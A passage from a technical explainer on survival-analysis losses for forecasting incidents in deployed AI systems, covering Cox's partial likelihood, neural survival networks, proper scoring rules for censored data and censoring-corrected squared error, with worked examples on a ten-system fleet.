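The partial likelihood uses a different probability. Given that some system had an incident at time t, it takes the chance that it was this particular one, out of all the systems still incident-free and under observation:

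exp(s(x)) / Σ exp(s of each system still at risk).

The baseline hazard appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The partial likelihood is the product of these fractions over all incidents. Systems without incidents are included in the denominators for as long as they are followed, so Cox's criterion does not discard them.

Suppose four of the ten systems have broad tasks and six have narrow ones. Broad-task systems caused the incidents at 0.5 and 1.0 years, and a narrow-task system caused the one at 1.5. If r is the hazard of a broad-task system relative to a narrow-task one, the partial likelihood is

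r/(4r + 6) × r/(3r + 6) × 1/(2r + 6),

which is largest at r = 4.2. No date appears in this formula. Had all three incidents happened in the first week, in the same order, the estimate would still be 4.2. Chen accordingly describes Cox's loss as a kind of ranking loss, since minimising it pushes the score of a system that has had an incident above the scores of those that outlasted it.

To forecast a date or a probability, the analyst must then estimate the baseline hazard. The usual method, due to Norman Breslow, divides one by the total relative hazard of the systems at risk at each incident, and sums the results. In the example, the baseline cumulative hazard is 1/22.9 + 1/18.6 + 1/14.4, or 0.167, by the end of the second year. This gives narrow-task systems a 15% chance of an incident within two years and broad-task systems a 50% chance. One of the six narrow-task systems and two of the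 four broad-task systems had an incident in that time.

A full likelihood with a constant hazard for each group gives almost the same comparison. The broad-task systems had two incidents in 5.5 system-years, or 0.36 per year, and the narrow-task systems had one in 11.5, or 0.087 per year, so the ratio is again 4.2. This model also gives mean times to an incident of 2.75 and 11.5 years. Cox's model cannot give these means because Breslow's estimate of the baseline hazard is zero after the last observed incident. The survival curve for the narrow-task systems therefore stays at 0.85 from 1.5 years onwards and has no median or mean.

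The two criteria are still closely related. Chen works through a derivation by Breslow that starts with the full likelihood and a baseline hazard that is constant between successive incidents. The derivation treats each incident-free system's follow-up as ending at the last incident before its actual end. Solving for the best hazard level in each gap and substituting it back gives Cox's partial likelihood plus a constant. In effect, the partial likelihood is a full likelihood with a baseline so flexible that it provides no information about times without incidents.

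That flexibility helps a forecaster who only wants to know which systems to inspect first, because a wrong assumption about how the hazard changes over time cannot distort the ranking. Predicting when an incident will happen also requires the baseline hazard, and a model trained without dates can only be used to estimate timing in a later step.

### Training a neural network on the full likelihood

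A neural network turns a system's features into a prediction through layers of adjustable weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, which is usually computed on a small batch of cases at each step. The full likelihood suits this procedure because it is a sum with one term per system. Gensheimer and Narasimhan (2018) point out in *A Scalable Discrete-Time Survival Model for Neural Networks* that each term of the partial likelihood depends on the network's output for every case with longer survival, so it cannot be computed exactly from a small batch.

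Getting both f(t) and S(c) from the network is difficult because S(c) is one minus the area under f up to c, and a freely shaped density would require a separate numerical integral for every system at every step. Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, give this as the reason many methods use the partial likelihood instead. Three designs avoid the integral, and the table gives the loss each assigns to a single system.

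| Network output | Incident at t, or in interval j | Incident-free at c, or through interval j |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull scale b and shape α | (t/b)^α − log[(α/b)(t/b)^(α−1)] | (c/b)^α |
| A hazard for each interval | −log hⱼ − Σ log(1 − hᵢ), over i < j | −Σ log(1 − hᵢ), over i ≤ j |
| A monotone curve S(t) | −log f(t), where f is minus the slope of S | −log S(c) |

With a parametric output, the network produces two positive numbers for each system, the scale b and the shape α of a Weibull distribution, which determine f and S. Fitting this distribution to the ten systems by maximum likelihood, without using any features, gives α = 1.41, b = 4.08 years and a mean of 3.7 years. A system with an incident at one year then has a loss of 1.78, and one that is incident-free at two years has a loss of 0.37. The fitted hazard rises with time, but the records are only 1.2 times as probable under this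 fit as under a constant hazard, so the three incidents give no real reason to believe that the hazard rises.

**Hazards by interval.** The second design divides time into intervals. For each interval, the network outputs the probability that a system entering it incident-free will have an incident during it. The loss is the ordinary logistic loss of a binary classifier, with one example for each incident-free system entering an interval. With two one-year intervals, the ten systems give ten examples for the first year, two of them with incidents, and eight for the second, one with an incident. A model without features estimates hazards of 2/10 and 1/8, so S(2) = 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, exactly the share of systems that went two years without an incident. The loss is 2.30 for the system that had its incident in the second year and 0.36 for each incident-free system.

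The method assumes nothing about the shape of the hazard beyond the choice of intervals, but systems whose follow-up ends partway through an interval are hard to count. *Survival stacking* (2021) explains that counting such a case in the interval may overestimate its survival and leaving it out underestimates it. Gensheimer and Narasimhan count a case if it was under observation for at least half of the interval. The method in *Survival stacking* has no chosen cut-points and predicts a yes-or-no outcome at each observed event time. Kvamme and Borgan instead use a network whose hazard is constant within each interval, which can use exact times.

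Researchers disagree about how finely to divide time. Gensheimer and Narasimhan mostly used 15 to 40 intervals and found that the exact cut-points mattered little. Kvamme and Borgan object that the simulations behind this finding had a single yes-or-no predictor and measured only how well the model ranked cases. In their own simulations, with 45 features and 37% of the training cases censored, they compared the predicted survival curves with the true ones. Their results with five intervals were very poor unless they interpolated the curves between cut-points, and coarser divisions worked better for small training sets than for large ones. The amount of data and the number of intervals mattered much more than which of their likelihood-based networks they used.

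An older network by Brown and colleagues (1997) used the same yes-or-no questions but trained on squared error, the squared gap between the predicted hazard and the answer. This method also keeps incident-free systems in the data, and without features it gives the same estimates as the likelihood. Gensheimer and Narasimhan show that the estimates no longer agree when hazards depend on features. The two losses differ clearly when incidents are rare. If a system has an incident, lowering its predicted hazard for that interval from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the squared gap only from 0.980 to 0.998, but raises the logistic loss from 4.6 to 6.9.

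SuMo-net, a monotone network designed by Rindt and colleagues, takes the time t and the features as inputs and returns the survival function S(t) directly. A survival function must never rise, so Rindt and colleagues make every weight on the path from t to the output non-negative by squaring unrestricted numbers. The network's raw output then increases with t, and a final transformation turns it into a falling probability. The density is minus the slope of S(t), which standard software computes exactly by automatic differentiation. With enough units and at least two hidden layers after time enters, such a network can approximate any survival function.

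Rindt and colleagues prove that no forecast beats the true distribution in expectation on the censored likelihood. They also tested SuMo-net on five real datasets with between 28% and 70% of cases censored, and it had the best average log-likelihood on held-out cases in all five. Some of that lead may be an artefact, because most of the rival models have no density and the researchers had to approximate one from their survival curves. The comparison with networks that output a Weibull distribution is exact, and SuMo-net beat them on all five datasets too (−0.38 against −0.47 on the most heavily censored one, where higher is better). On a second measure, which scores the predicted survival probabilities across a range of dates, SuMo-net came first on only two of the five.

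None of these datasets resembles the records of AI incidents. The smallest contained about 1,100 observed events, whereas Ren and colleagues had 43 recalls. A network can fit 43 events in many ways that the likelihood alone cannot distinguish. So few events can support little more than a Weibull model with a handful of features, or a constant hazard for each broad type of system. These simpler models use the same loss as a network, so an analyst can switch to a network later without changing the loss.

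### Late entry and uncertain dates

Monitoring often begins after deployment. Suppose an operator starts to log incidents in a fleet that is already running, and includes only systems with a clean history. A system that enters the log at age a had to be incident-free until then, or it would not be there. Chen's example of this problem is a study of lifespans that recruits in a retirement home, where nobody who died young can appear. The remedy is to divide each contribution by the probability of reaching the age of entry:

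f(t)/S(a) with an incident at t, and S(c)/S(a) without one.

Since S(c)/S(a) = exp(−[H(c) − H(a)]), only the hazard between entry and the end of follow-up counts. Suppose an eleventh system joins the ten, having run for three years before the log began and then for one more without an incident. It contributes one year, which lowers the estimated hazard from 0.176 to 3/18, or 0.167 per year. Counting all four years would give 0.143 and make the fleet look safer than the evidence warrants.

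The date of an incident may also be uncertain. If an inspection at time u finds that an incident has happened since the previous inspection at time l, the contribution is the probability of an incident between the two:

S(l) − S(u).

When there was no earlier inspection, l is zero and the contribution is 1 − S(u). The same expression applies to an incident when the records give only the date it was reported, with no indication of how long the harm had already been going on. For late entrants, the analyst again divides by S(a).

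Imprecise dates cost surprisingly little. If the operator of the ten systems had inspected them only at the end of each year, the records would show two incidents in the first year, one in the second and seven systems with none. Under a constant hazard the likelihood is

(1 − exp(−λ))² × (exp(−λ) − exp(−2λ)) × exp(−14λ),

which is largest at λ = 0.182 per year, against 0.176 from the exact dates. The mean falls from 5.7 years to 5.5. Squared error would need an invented date for each of the three incidents, in addition to the seven it already lacks.

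## Which training losses reward the true forecast

The censored likelihood is one of several losses that use incident-free time. Under any of them, no wrong forecast should have a lower expected loss than the true one. Statisticians call a loss that meets this requirement a proper scoring rule.

Suppose 30% of systems of some kind have an incident within two years, and a model gives every such system the probability p. Score the model by squared error, counting an incident as 1 and no incident as 0. The expected loss is 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is smallest at the true rate, p = 0.3. Squared error is a proper loss for probabilities, meaning that forecasting the true probability minimizes the expected loss. Absolute error is not proper. Its expected value here is 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 0, so a model trained on it would learn to forecast no incidents among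 these systems.

More data cannot correct the error caused by an improper loss. As the dataset grows, the average loss gets closer to its expected value, which a wrong forecast minimizes, so the fitted model gets closer to that wrong forecast. Yanagisawa (2023) warns in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* that a network trained on an improper loss may find a forecast that scores better than the true one but looks very different from it.

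A loss can be proper and still be useless for training. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loss that equals 42 whatever the forecast. It is proper because no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true one, but a model could learn nothing from it. A loss is strictly proper if only the true forecast attains the lowest expected loss.

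With censored data, the expected loss averages over both incident times and follow-up times. Rindt and colleagues call a loss proper only if forecasting the true distribution gives the lowest expected loss for every distribution of incident times, every distribution of follow-up times and every set of features.

### Why the censored likelihood is proper

The proof by Rindt and colleagues starts by fixing the follow-up at some value c. Let f and S be the true density and survival function, and q and Q those of the forecast. An incident at time t costs the forecast −log q(t). With probability S(c) there is no incident by c, which costs −log Q(c). The expected loss is

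−∫₀ᶜ f(t) log q(t) dt − S(c) log Q(c).

The true forecast has the same expression with f and S in place of q and Q. Subtracting it gives the extra loss from being wrong:

∫₀ᶜ f(t) log[f(t)/q(t)] dt + S(c) log[S(c)/Q(c)].

This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here it compares the true and forecast distributions of what can be recorded by time c, which is either the time of an incident or the absence of one.

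A short argument shows that it cannot be negative. Since log x never exceeds x − 1, log(f/q) is at least 1 − q/f. Using this in both terms, the extra loss is at least

∫₀ᶜ [f(t) − q(t)] dt + S(c) − Q(c).

Under either distribution, the probability of an incident by c and the probability of no incident by c add up to 1, so this lower bound is 1 − 1 = 0. A wrong forecast therefore cannot have a lower expected loss than the true forecast at any fixed follow-up time, so it cannot have a lower expected loss on average over follow-up times either.

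The last step requires independent censoring, because fixing the follow-up at c must not change the distribution of incident times. Rindt and colleagues also assume that the divergence between truth and forecast is finite. This assumption is mild, since a forecast that rules out something that does happen has an infinite loss anyway.

Under a constant hazard the extra loss has a simple form. If the true hazard is λ and the forecast is r times as high, it equals

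[1 − S(c)] × (r − 1 − log r),

which is zero at r = 1 and positive everywhere else. With a true hazard of 0.1 per year and two years of follow-up, a forecast of twice the true hazard costs an extra 0.056 per system. With one month of follow-up it costs only 0.0025. A short follow-up makes the right answer harder to find but doesn't move it.

If no system has more than two years of follow-up, two forecasts that agree for two years and differ afterwards have the same loss. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, point out that this is true of any score computed from such records. Zobolas and colleagues make the stronger claim that the censored likelihood can become improper under finite follow-up. The inequality above holds for any c, even if some systems never have an incident, so their result presumably depends on a different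 set-up. In their simulations, the censored likelihood behaved as a strictly proper loss should.

Dividing time into intervals causes a smaller problem. Yanagisawa explains that when follow-up ends partway through an interval, an exact score requires the probability of an incident in the rest of that interval, which can be calculated only from the true distribution. The resulting error is negligible when intervals are narrow.

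### Two scores on which a false forecast wins

Time-dependent concordance is a common measure of how well a survival model ranks cases. It uses pairs of systems in which one has an incident while the other is still incident-free and under observation. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gave the system that had the incident the lower probability of surviving past the time of that incident.

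Rindt and colleagues constructed a case in which a false forecast gets a better concordance than the true one. It has two equally common kinds of system. The first has incidents only in odd-numbered years, up to the ninth, and the second follows the same pattern one year later. The first kind's true survival curve is therefore never above the second's. But only the second kind has incidents in even-numbered years, so the true curves put the pairs compared in those years in the wrong order. A false forecast can order them correctly if its curves cross repeatedly, so that the kind currently having incidents always has the lower curve. This forecast has a concordance of 0.749, against 0.541 for the true one. The censored likelihood favors the true forecast, with an average loss of 1.375 against 11.029 for the false one.

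An inspector might use the false curves to see which kind of system is more likely to have an incident right now, but the curves are useless for estimating the probability of an incident within a year.

The two measures also part company on real data. Rindt and colleagues trained SuMo-net, their monotone network, under many settings on five datasets and ranked the results by each measure. The rank correlation between likelihood and concordance averaged only 0.17. DeepHit, a rival network whose training loss includes a ranking term, had the highest concordance on four of the five datasets and the lowest likelihood on four. (Its likelihood is approximate.)

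The second score is an adaptation of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(s) is the forecast probability of an incident by time s, the CRPS for an incident at t is

∫₀ᵗ F(s)² ds + ∫ₜ^∞ [1 − F(s)]² ds.

The first integral covers the time before the incident and penalises any probability that it has already happened, and the second covers the time afterwards and penalises any probability that it has not. The CRPS is strictly proper for complete data. In 2020 Avati and colleagues proposed the survival-CRPS for censored data. For an incident-free system, it keeps only the first integral, taken up to c.

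The flaw comes from the part of the loss after follow-up ends. Suppose every system has the same follow-up, c. Incident-free systems drop out at c, so only systems that had an incident add to the loss after that. Their loss is lowest when F is 1 beyond c. The loss therefore pushes the forecast towards predicting an incident for every system by the end of follow-up.

When the true hazard is 0.1 per year and follow-up lasts two years, the constant-hazard forecast with the lowest expected survival-CRPS loss is 0.32 per year. Its expected loss is 0.31, compared with 0.77 for a forecast of the true hazard. A model trained with this loss would forecast an average of about 3 years until the first incident, when the true average is 10 years.

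Rindt and colleagues drew event times from an exponential distribution with mean 100, cut off at 200, and follow-up times from an exponential distribution with mean 10, so the event was recorded in only about 9% of cases. Lower scores are better under both losses. Survival-CRPS strongly favors a false forecast with mean 25, which scores 1.646 while the true forecast scores 3.884. The true forecast does better under the censored likelihood, with 0.513 against 0.626.

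### Scoring only the events that have happened

A loss that is proper on complete data stops being proper if the analyst applies it only to systems that have had an incident. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows this with five imaginary forecasters and 10,000 simulated products. Each product's time to failure is the sum of three random durations with means of three, two and one months.

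The best-informed forecaster knows the first two parts and has the right distribution for the third. A pessimist and an optimist also know the first two parts, but the pessimist thinks the third averages half a month and the optimist thinks it averages three months. The partly informed forecaster knows only the first part, and the least informed knows only the overall distribution. Both make the best use of what they know. The table gives each forecaster's mean CRPS, where lower is better.

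| Forecaster | All failures known | Only failures in first 4 months | All products, score stopped at 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-informed | 0.495 | 0.315 | 0.232 |
| Pessimist | 0.576 | 0.237 | 0.275 |
| Optimist | 1.001 | 1.127 | 0.380 |
| Partly informed | 0.949 | 0.841 | 0.440 |
| Least informed | 1.374 | 1.749 | 0.627 |

After four months, about 21% of the products have failed. When forecasts are scored only on those products, the pessimist beats the best-informed forecaster. Products that fail early tend to have had a short third part, so a forecast that is too short for products in general suits this group better. Taggart and colleagues note that the ideal strategy would be to forecast the distribution of failure times given that failure comes within four months. The same problem arose with squared error when the analyst dropped the incident-free systems, and using a better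 loss on the same selected cases doesn't fix it.

The last column keeps all the products and stops the CRPS integral at six months. The best-informed forecaster is first again.

The ranking of the optimist and the partly informed forecaster, however, depends on the horizon. The optimist is ahead at six months, but at twelve months the scores are 0.943 and 0.920 and the partly informed forecaster is ahead. Propriety guarantees that the true forecast scores best on average, but it doesn't determine how forecasts that are imperfect in different ways rank against each other, so two analysts who both use proper losses may choose different models.

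### Censoring the forecast as the data were censored

Jonkers and colleagues give a general method for constructing proper losses, building on earlier work on scoring part of a distribution. The records contain the smaller of the true incident time T and c. The analyst censors the forecast in the same way, keeping its probabilities up to c and combining everything later into a single outcome, "no incident by c". The forecast and data then have the same form, so the analyst can compare them using any proper score for complete data.

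With the log score, an incident at t costs −log f(t) and an incident-free system costs −log S(c), which is the censored likelihood. With the CRPS, the result is

∫₀ᵗ F(s)² ds + ∫ₜᶜ [1 − F(s)]² ds with an incident at t, and ∫₀ᶜ F(s)² ds without one.

This loss differs from survival-CRPS only in the upper limit of one integral. With a true hazard of 0.1 per year and two years of follow-up, the true forecast now has an expected loss of 0.16, and the false forecast of 0.32 per year has an expected loss of 0.23.

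The recipe also works for the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability of an incident by a chosen horizon and the yes-or-no outcome. A system contributes zero unless its follow-up reaches the horizon, even if it has already had an incident. To see why, suppose 100 systems have two years of follow-up and 100 have one year, all with a hazard of 0.1 per year. The two-year outcome is known for all the older systems, but only for the nine or ten newer ones that have already had an incident. Counting those newer systems would suggest that 25% of systems have an incident within two years, when the true figure is 18%.

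Squared error is sound when applied to the predicted probability of an incident within two years, because whether an incident occurred in that period is known for every system with two years of follow-up. The time of the incident is still unknown for any of those systems that have not yet had one.

The recipe can also make squared error on times proper, though not strictly proper, because the loss depends on only one average from the forecast. The analyst compares a system's two recorded years with the average incident-free time that the model predicts within those two years, rather than with the model's mean incident time. This works because the model supplies a whole survival curve. Taggart and colleagues prove that no suitable score exists for a single predicted mean.

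The next table shows the results of fitting a constant hazard to the ten systems with each loss. Three of the ten had an incident within two years.

| Loss | Chance of an incident within 2 years | Mean incident time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Censored likelihood | 30% | 5.7 |
| CRPS stopped at the end of follow-up | 30% | 5.5 |
| Brier score at two years | 30% | 5.6 |
| Squared error on incident-free time within two years | 28% | 6.0 |
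| Survival-CRPS | 56% | 2.4 |
| Squared error, follow-up entered as incident time | 69% | 1.7 |

The first four losses are proper and nearly agree, although all but the censored likelihood use squared error in some form. They differ from the last two in how they treat the time after follow-up ends.

The recipe requires the follow-up time of every system, including those that have had an incident. If the records close on a single date, the follow-up time is the time from deployment to that date. Medical studies often lack follow-up times for patients who died, because those patients have no later date of leaving the study. In that case, Jonkers and colleagues average the loss over all the follow-up times the patient might have had, which for the Brier score gives the usual inverse weighting by the chance of follow-up. The log score needs no such averaging, because the follow-up distribution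 drops out of the censored likelihood.

Averaging must not depend on the forecast being tested. Yanagisawa proved that several scores are proper if certain weights come from the true distribution. Nobody has that distribution, so the obvious substitute is the forecast itself. Jonkers and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings, and the log version ranked the true forecast second in three of them. In a setting designed to expose the weakness, a forecast that put almost every event at the end of the time range had a Brier-type score of 0.37, against 0.50 for the true forecast (lower is better). The false forecast scored better because the weights came from it, so cases with missing outcomes counted as late events.

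### What changes when models train on these losses

SuMo-net achieved a better likelihood than its rivals, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the loss because the networks also differed in design. Kopper, Rügamer and colleagues (2024) varied only the training loss in *On Training Survival Models with Scoring Rules*. They trained one kind of network with the censored likelihood and with three scores that weight cases by their chance of follow-up.

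The choice of training loss made very little difference. On data from 2,232 breast cancer patients, the four versions scored between 13.4 and 13.6 on a common measure, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 across 25 random splits of the data. On 1,500 simulated cases, they scored between 8.3 and 8.6. In a separate benchmark, even a network trained on survival-CRPS did about as well as one trained on a weighted score.

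Kopper and colleagues also checked whether scoring rules could recover known parameters. They simulated 1,500 event times with about 28% censoring, repeated this 100 times, and compared the estimates with those from maximum likelihood. Estimating with the scoring rules recovered the parameters slightly less accurately than maximum likelihood and predicted almost as well.

These results suggest that the choice among reasonable losses matters little when events are common, but they are less reassuring for AI incidents. In the simulation, 28% of cases were censored, whereas 95% of the AI-enabled medical devices had no recall. The common measure is also a problem, because it gives censored cases a weight of zero and reweights the events to represent them. If all ten systems have two years of follow-up, the weights are equal and the measure covers only the three incidents, which is the same mistake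 that ranked the pessimist first.

Jonkers and colleagues tested the larger question of whether to account for censoring at all. They used a network that turns random noise into simulated event times, and trained it on the energy score, which extends the CRPS to several event times at once. The naive version treated every follow-up time as an event. The other cut off its simulated times at the end of follow-up before scoring them. (This is a comparison of two energy scores, so it bears on squared error only by analogy.)

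In one simulation, each case had two event times and a random follow-up period, and about 36% of the event times were censored. The naive network had a censored energy score of 0.552, while the other network scored 0.490, close to the true distribution's 0.484. With ten event times per case, the naive network scored 1.640, the other network 1.338, and the true distribution 1.313.

The gain almost vanished when all cases had the same follow-up, with scores of 0.644 and 0.640. This does not show that naive training is safe, because a naive network learns the distribution of the recorded times, which is correct up to the end of follow-up, and these scores do not measure the error beyond that point. The naive network scored 1.394 and the other network 1.324 against the complete event times, which are available in a simulation. An analyst whose AI systems all have equal follow-up could not run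 this check, because the complete times would be unknown.

Networks trained on the censored likelihood assumed Weibull distributions, which did not match the simulation. They did somewhat worse on the censored score, and the best of them scored 0.515 with two event times and random follow-up. With ten event times, they came closer to the complete distribution, scoring as low as 12.4 against 14.3 for networks trained on the censored energy score. An assumed shape can improve the forecast beyond the range of the data even when the shape is wrong, but the analyst could not tell from the records that it had.

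The largest test used intensive-care records with 4.8 million training rows, each a moment at which the model predicted the time to two forms of kidney injury. Discharge or death ended the follow-up, and accounting for this censoring lowered the joint energy score from 43.4 to 30.9. The Brier score for either injury barely changed at six hours, from 0.023 to 0.022, but fell from 0.081 to 0.071 at 24 hours. None of these experiments used AI incidents, and all of them had far more events than AI incident data do.

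### The penalty for one missed incident

The log score has no upper limit, which is a common worry. In the concordance example, the false forecast had an average loss of 11.029 because it gave almost no probability to times when incidents happened.

Suppose 1,000 systems run for a year and ten have an incident. A plain forecast gives each system a 1% chance. A sharper forecast gives nine of those ten a 90% chance and the other 991 systems a chance near zero, so it misses one incident. If that near-zero chance is one in a million, the sharper forecast has a total log loss of 14.8, well below the plain forecast's 56.0. If it is one in 10³⁰, the sharper forecast's log loss is 70.0, which is worse than the plain forecast's, although the sharper forecast is far more useful. Its total Brier score is 1.1 in both cases, against 9.9 for the plain forecast.

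The penalty is decisive only when a forecast is absurdly confident, such as one that puts the odds of an incident at one in 10³⁰, and in that case it may be fair. It is also easy to limit. Mixing 99% of the sharper forecast with 1% of the plain one caps the loss from the missed incident at 9.2 and reduces the total from 70.0 to 10.3. The mixture adds at most 0.01 to the loss for any system.

The log score's severity also helps to expose forecasts that understate a small risk. Suppose the true chance of an incident is 1% and a model forecasts 0.1%. The model's average extra loss reaches twice its standard error after about 1,070 systems under the log score and about 1,960 under the Brier score. If the model instead forecasts 1% when the true chance is 0.1%, the Brier score needs fewer systems, about 200 against 470. For AI incidents, understating the risk is usually the more harmful error,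 which favours the log score.

The Brier score and the CRPS are safer than the log score when incident records are unreliable. If someone attributes an incident to the wrong system, the log score can pull the whole model towards fitting an event that system never had. The Brier score limits the loss for that system to 1, and the CRPS limits it to the length of the system's follow-up. Both remain proper if the analyst censors the forecast before scoring it, so the analyst can replace the log score without going back to squared error on incident times.

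## Squared error corrected for censoring

Squared error on observed times is biased because late incidents are less likely than early ones to fall within the follow-up. An analyst who knows each incident's chance of falling within it can correct the bias by weighting the incident by the inverse of that chance. An incident with a one-in-four chance counts four times, once for itself and three times for similar incidents that came too late to be recorded.

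Inverse probability of censoring weighting (IPCW) corrects squared error for censoring. *Deep Learning for Survival Outcomes* (Steingrimsson, 2019) gives the main argument for losses of this kind. Weighted squared error assumes no shape for the distribution of event times, and it becomes ordinary squared error when nothing is censored. Most survival networks either assume such a shape or rely on proportional hazards, and their losses do not reduce to any familiar loss without censoring.

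### Why the weights work

As before, G(t) is the probability that follow-up lasts at least until t. For a single forecast m, the weighted loss is

(1/n) Σ (t − m)² / G(t),

where the sum runs over systems with an observed incident and n counts all systems.

Consider the systems whose first incident happens at time t. Under independent censoring, a share G(t) of them have long enough follow-up for the incident to be on record. Each of those contributes (t − m)²/G(t) and the rest contribute nothing, so the average contribution is

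G(t) × (t − m)² / G(t) = (t − m)².

Averaging over all incident times gives E[(T − m)²], the loss an analyst would compute if every incident were recorded. When follow-up depends on a system's features x, the same argument works with G(t | x).

The two G(t)s cancel only if G(t) is above zero at every time when an incident can happen. Even then, large weights can make the forecast unreliable. Suppose the number of deployments has long doubled every year, so that half of all systems have at least one year of follow-up, a quarter have at least two, and so on. An incident at three years then has a weight of 8, and an incident at five years has a weight of 32. With a hazard of 0.1 per year, the weights grow so much faster than late incidents become rare that the weighted sum of incident times has infinite variance, and one late incident can determine the forecast.

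For this reason the theory requires G(t) to stay above a fixed positive floor. Given such a floor and enough smoothness, Ausset and colleagues prove that a model trained on weighted squared error approaches the best available forecast about as fast as one trained on complete data, apart from the error in estimating G. In their simulations, imposing a badly chosen floor on G made the results much worse, and the true weights sometimes gave a less accurate estimate than smoothed ones because they can become arbitrarily large.

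### The weighted answer for the ten systems

All ten systems have two years of follow-up, so G(t) is 1 up to two years and 0 afterwards. Each of the three observed incidents therefore has a weight of 1, and the weighted forecast is their plain mean, 1.0 year. Dropping the incident-free systems gave the same forecast.

Adding up the weights can reveal this problem. When G stays above zero, the weights of the observed incidents add up, on average, to the number of systems in the data. Here they add up to three instead of ten. The observed incidents don't represent the other seven systems, because any incident those systems have will come after two years, and the data include no incidents that late.

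Software often hides this problem. When estimating G, Steingrimsson kept it above zero by relabelling the longest 10% of recorded times within each group of similar cases as events. If an analyst did the same with the ten systems and then trained on the relabelled data, one incident-free system would be counted as having an incident at two years, and the forecast would rise to 1.25 years, which is no better justified than 1.0.

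### Forecasting the restricted mean instead

The usual remedy is to change the target to the restricted mean up to a horizon τ, E[min(T, τ)], which is the average incident-free time in a system's first τ years. With a two-year horizon, a system that is incident-free at two years has a known value of exactly 2, so none of the ten systems is censored. Minimizing squared error gives 1.7 years, the same figure that came from entering follow-up time as incident time. This is a correct estimate of the restricted mean because the operator followed all ten systems for the full two years.

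Restricted means differ little when incidents are rare. Over two years, the restricted mean is 1.81 years for a hazard of 0.1 per year and 1.90 years for a hazard of 0.05. The shortfall from two years, 0.19 and 0.10 respectively, is easier to interpret because it nearly halves when the hazard halves. About 170 systems of each kind are enough for the difference between the two means to reach twice its standard error, not many more than the 130 needed to compare the shares of systems that have an incident.

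Weights become useful when follow-up varies. Suppose 100 systems have two years of follow-up and 100 have one year, all with a hazard of 0.1. On average, 90.5 of the second group are incident-free at one year, and their two-year values are unknown. Only half the systems have follow-up beyond one year, so G is 1 in the first year and one half in the second. First-year incidents therefore count once, while second-year incidents and systems that complete two years without an incident count twice. The weights total 200, and the weighted mean is 1.81 years, the true value. Leaving out the 90.5 systems and not weighting the rest gives 1.70, and entering one year for each of the 90.5 gives 1.38.

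### Filling in the missing times

Steingrimsson calls IPCW inefficient because it uses incident-free systems with incomplete follow-up only to estimate G, the censoring distribution. Two other losses use those systems directly.

The Buckley–James loss, named after a 1979 method for linear regression, replaces each unknown squared error with its expected value. If a system has had no incident by c, this value is the average of (T − m)² over incident times later than c, calculated from a survival model that the analyst must fit first. The method needs no weights. For a single forecast, it amounts to filling in E[T | T > c] as the missing incident time.

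Under the constant hazard fitted to the ten systems, an incident-free system at two years can expect another 5.7 years, so the filled-in value is 7.7. The forecast is then

(3 + 7 × 7.7)/10 = 5.7 years,

the same as the censored likelihood gave. With the normal distribution fitted earlier by Tobin's method, the filled-in value is 3.3 years and the forecast is 2.6, again the likelihood's own answer. Squared error adds nothing here to the survival model that supplied the missing times. It can add something when the second model has features and a more flexible form than the first.

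The doubly robust loss combines weighting with filling in. Write ℓ(t) for the squared error (t − m)² and ℓ̄(c) for its expected value given no incident by c. A system then contributes

ℓ(t)/G(t) − A(t) with an incident at t, and ℓ̄(c)/G(c) − A(c) without one.

The correction A(u) integrates ℓ̄(s)/G(s) up to u, weighting each moment s by the rate at which follow-up ends then. Without it, the filled-in values would be counted twice, because the weighted incidents already represent them.

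The 200 systems show why the result is right if either model is right. Among systems incident-free at one year, the true average incident-free time over two years is 1.95. Let k be the analyst's estimate of this average, and g the assumed chance that follow-up continues into the second year, which is really one half. The loss gives each newer system the value k, and each older system the value

[y − (1 − g)k]/g,

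where y is its own recorded time, up to two years. If g is correct, the older systems average 3.90 − k. Averaged with the newer systems' k, that gives 1.95 whatever the value of k. If k is correct, the older systems average 1.95 whatever the value of g, and so do the newer ones. With both wrong, say k = 1.5 and g = 0.8, the result is 1.78.

The term "doubly robust" can refer to different guarantees. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects with survival outcomes via a deep survival learner* describes a doubly robust method that tolerates an error in either the outcome model or the model of who receives treatment, but still needs a correct censoring model.

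Steingrimsson and Morrison (2020), in *Deep learning for survival outcomes*, prove that minimising either loss is equivalent to replacing each system's time with a single adjusted value and then minimising ordinary squared error. An analyst can therefore compute the adjusted values once and give them to any regression program. However, each squared-error model predicts one quantity at one horizon, so a full survival curve requires many separate fits.

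### Experiments against Cox-based models

Steingrimsson and Morrison tested the two losses on a neural network with one hidden layer of 15 units. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times, with 1,000 training cases and 30 features, and measured the squared distance between each prediction and the true value. The targets were the probability of surviving past the median event time and a restricted mean.

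In one simulation, hazards were proportional and about 47% of cases were censored. The network matched a Cox model on survival probabilities and did slightly worse on the restricted mean. In the other, hazards were not proportional and about 18% of cases were censored, and the network was much more accurate than the Cox model. In both simulations, it outperformed DeepSurv (a neural network trained on Cox's partial likelihood) and a random survival forest (which averages many decision trees). The two losses gave similar results.

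However, these comparisons change more than the loss. In the second simulation, event times depended on the absolute value of a sum of five features. The Cox model allowed only straight-line effects, and since the sum was as likely to be negative as positive, it had no straight-line effect to find. It would have failed there even with proportional hazards. DeepSurv could represent such an effect, but its hidden layer had only two units. (The researchers chose that size because the software's default did worse.)

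In the 2019 version, Steingrimsson used a random survival forest to fill in the missing values, and a network trained on the filled-in values was still more accurate than the forest. This second step of training can therefore improve on the survival model it starts from.

On real data from 144 breast cancer patients, 67% of them censored, the corrected losses did as well as or better than a penalised Cox model and the forests. DeepSurv, this time with five hidden units, was also among the best methods, so there is no clear reason here to prefer either loss.

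Hu, Ji and Li independently tested the same losses in *Estimating heterogeneous survival treatment effect in observational data using machine learning* (2020). They simulated 5,000 patients who received one of two treatments, and used each method to estimate how much the choice of treatment would change a patient's median survival. The table gives the average error in their most complex setting.

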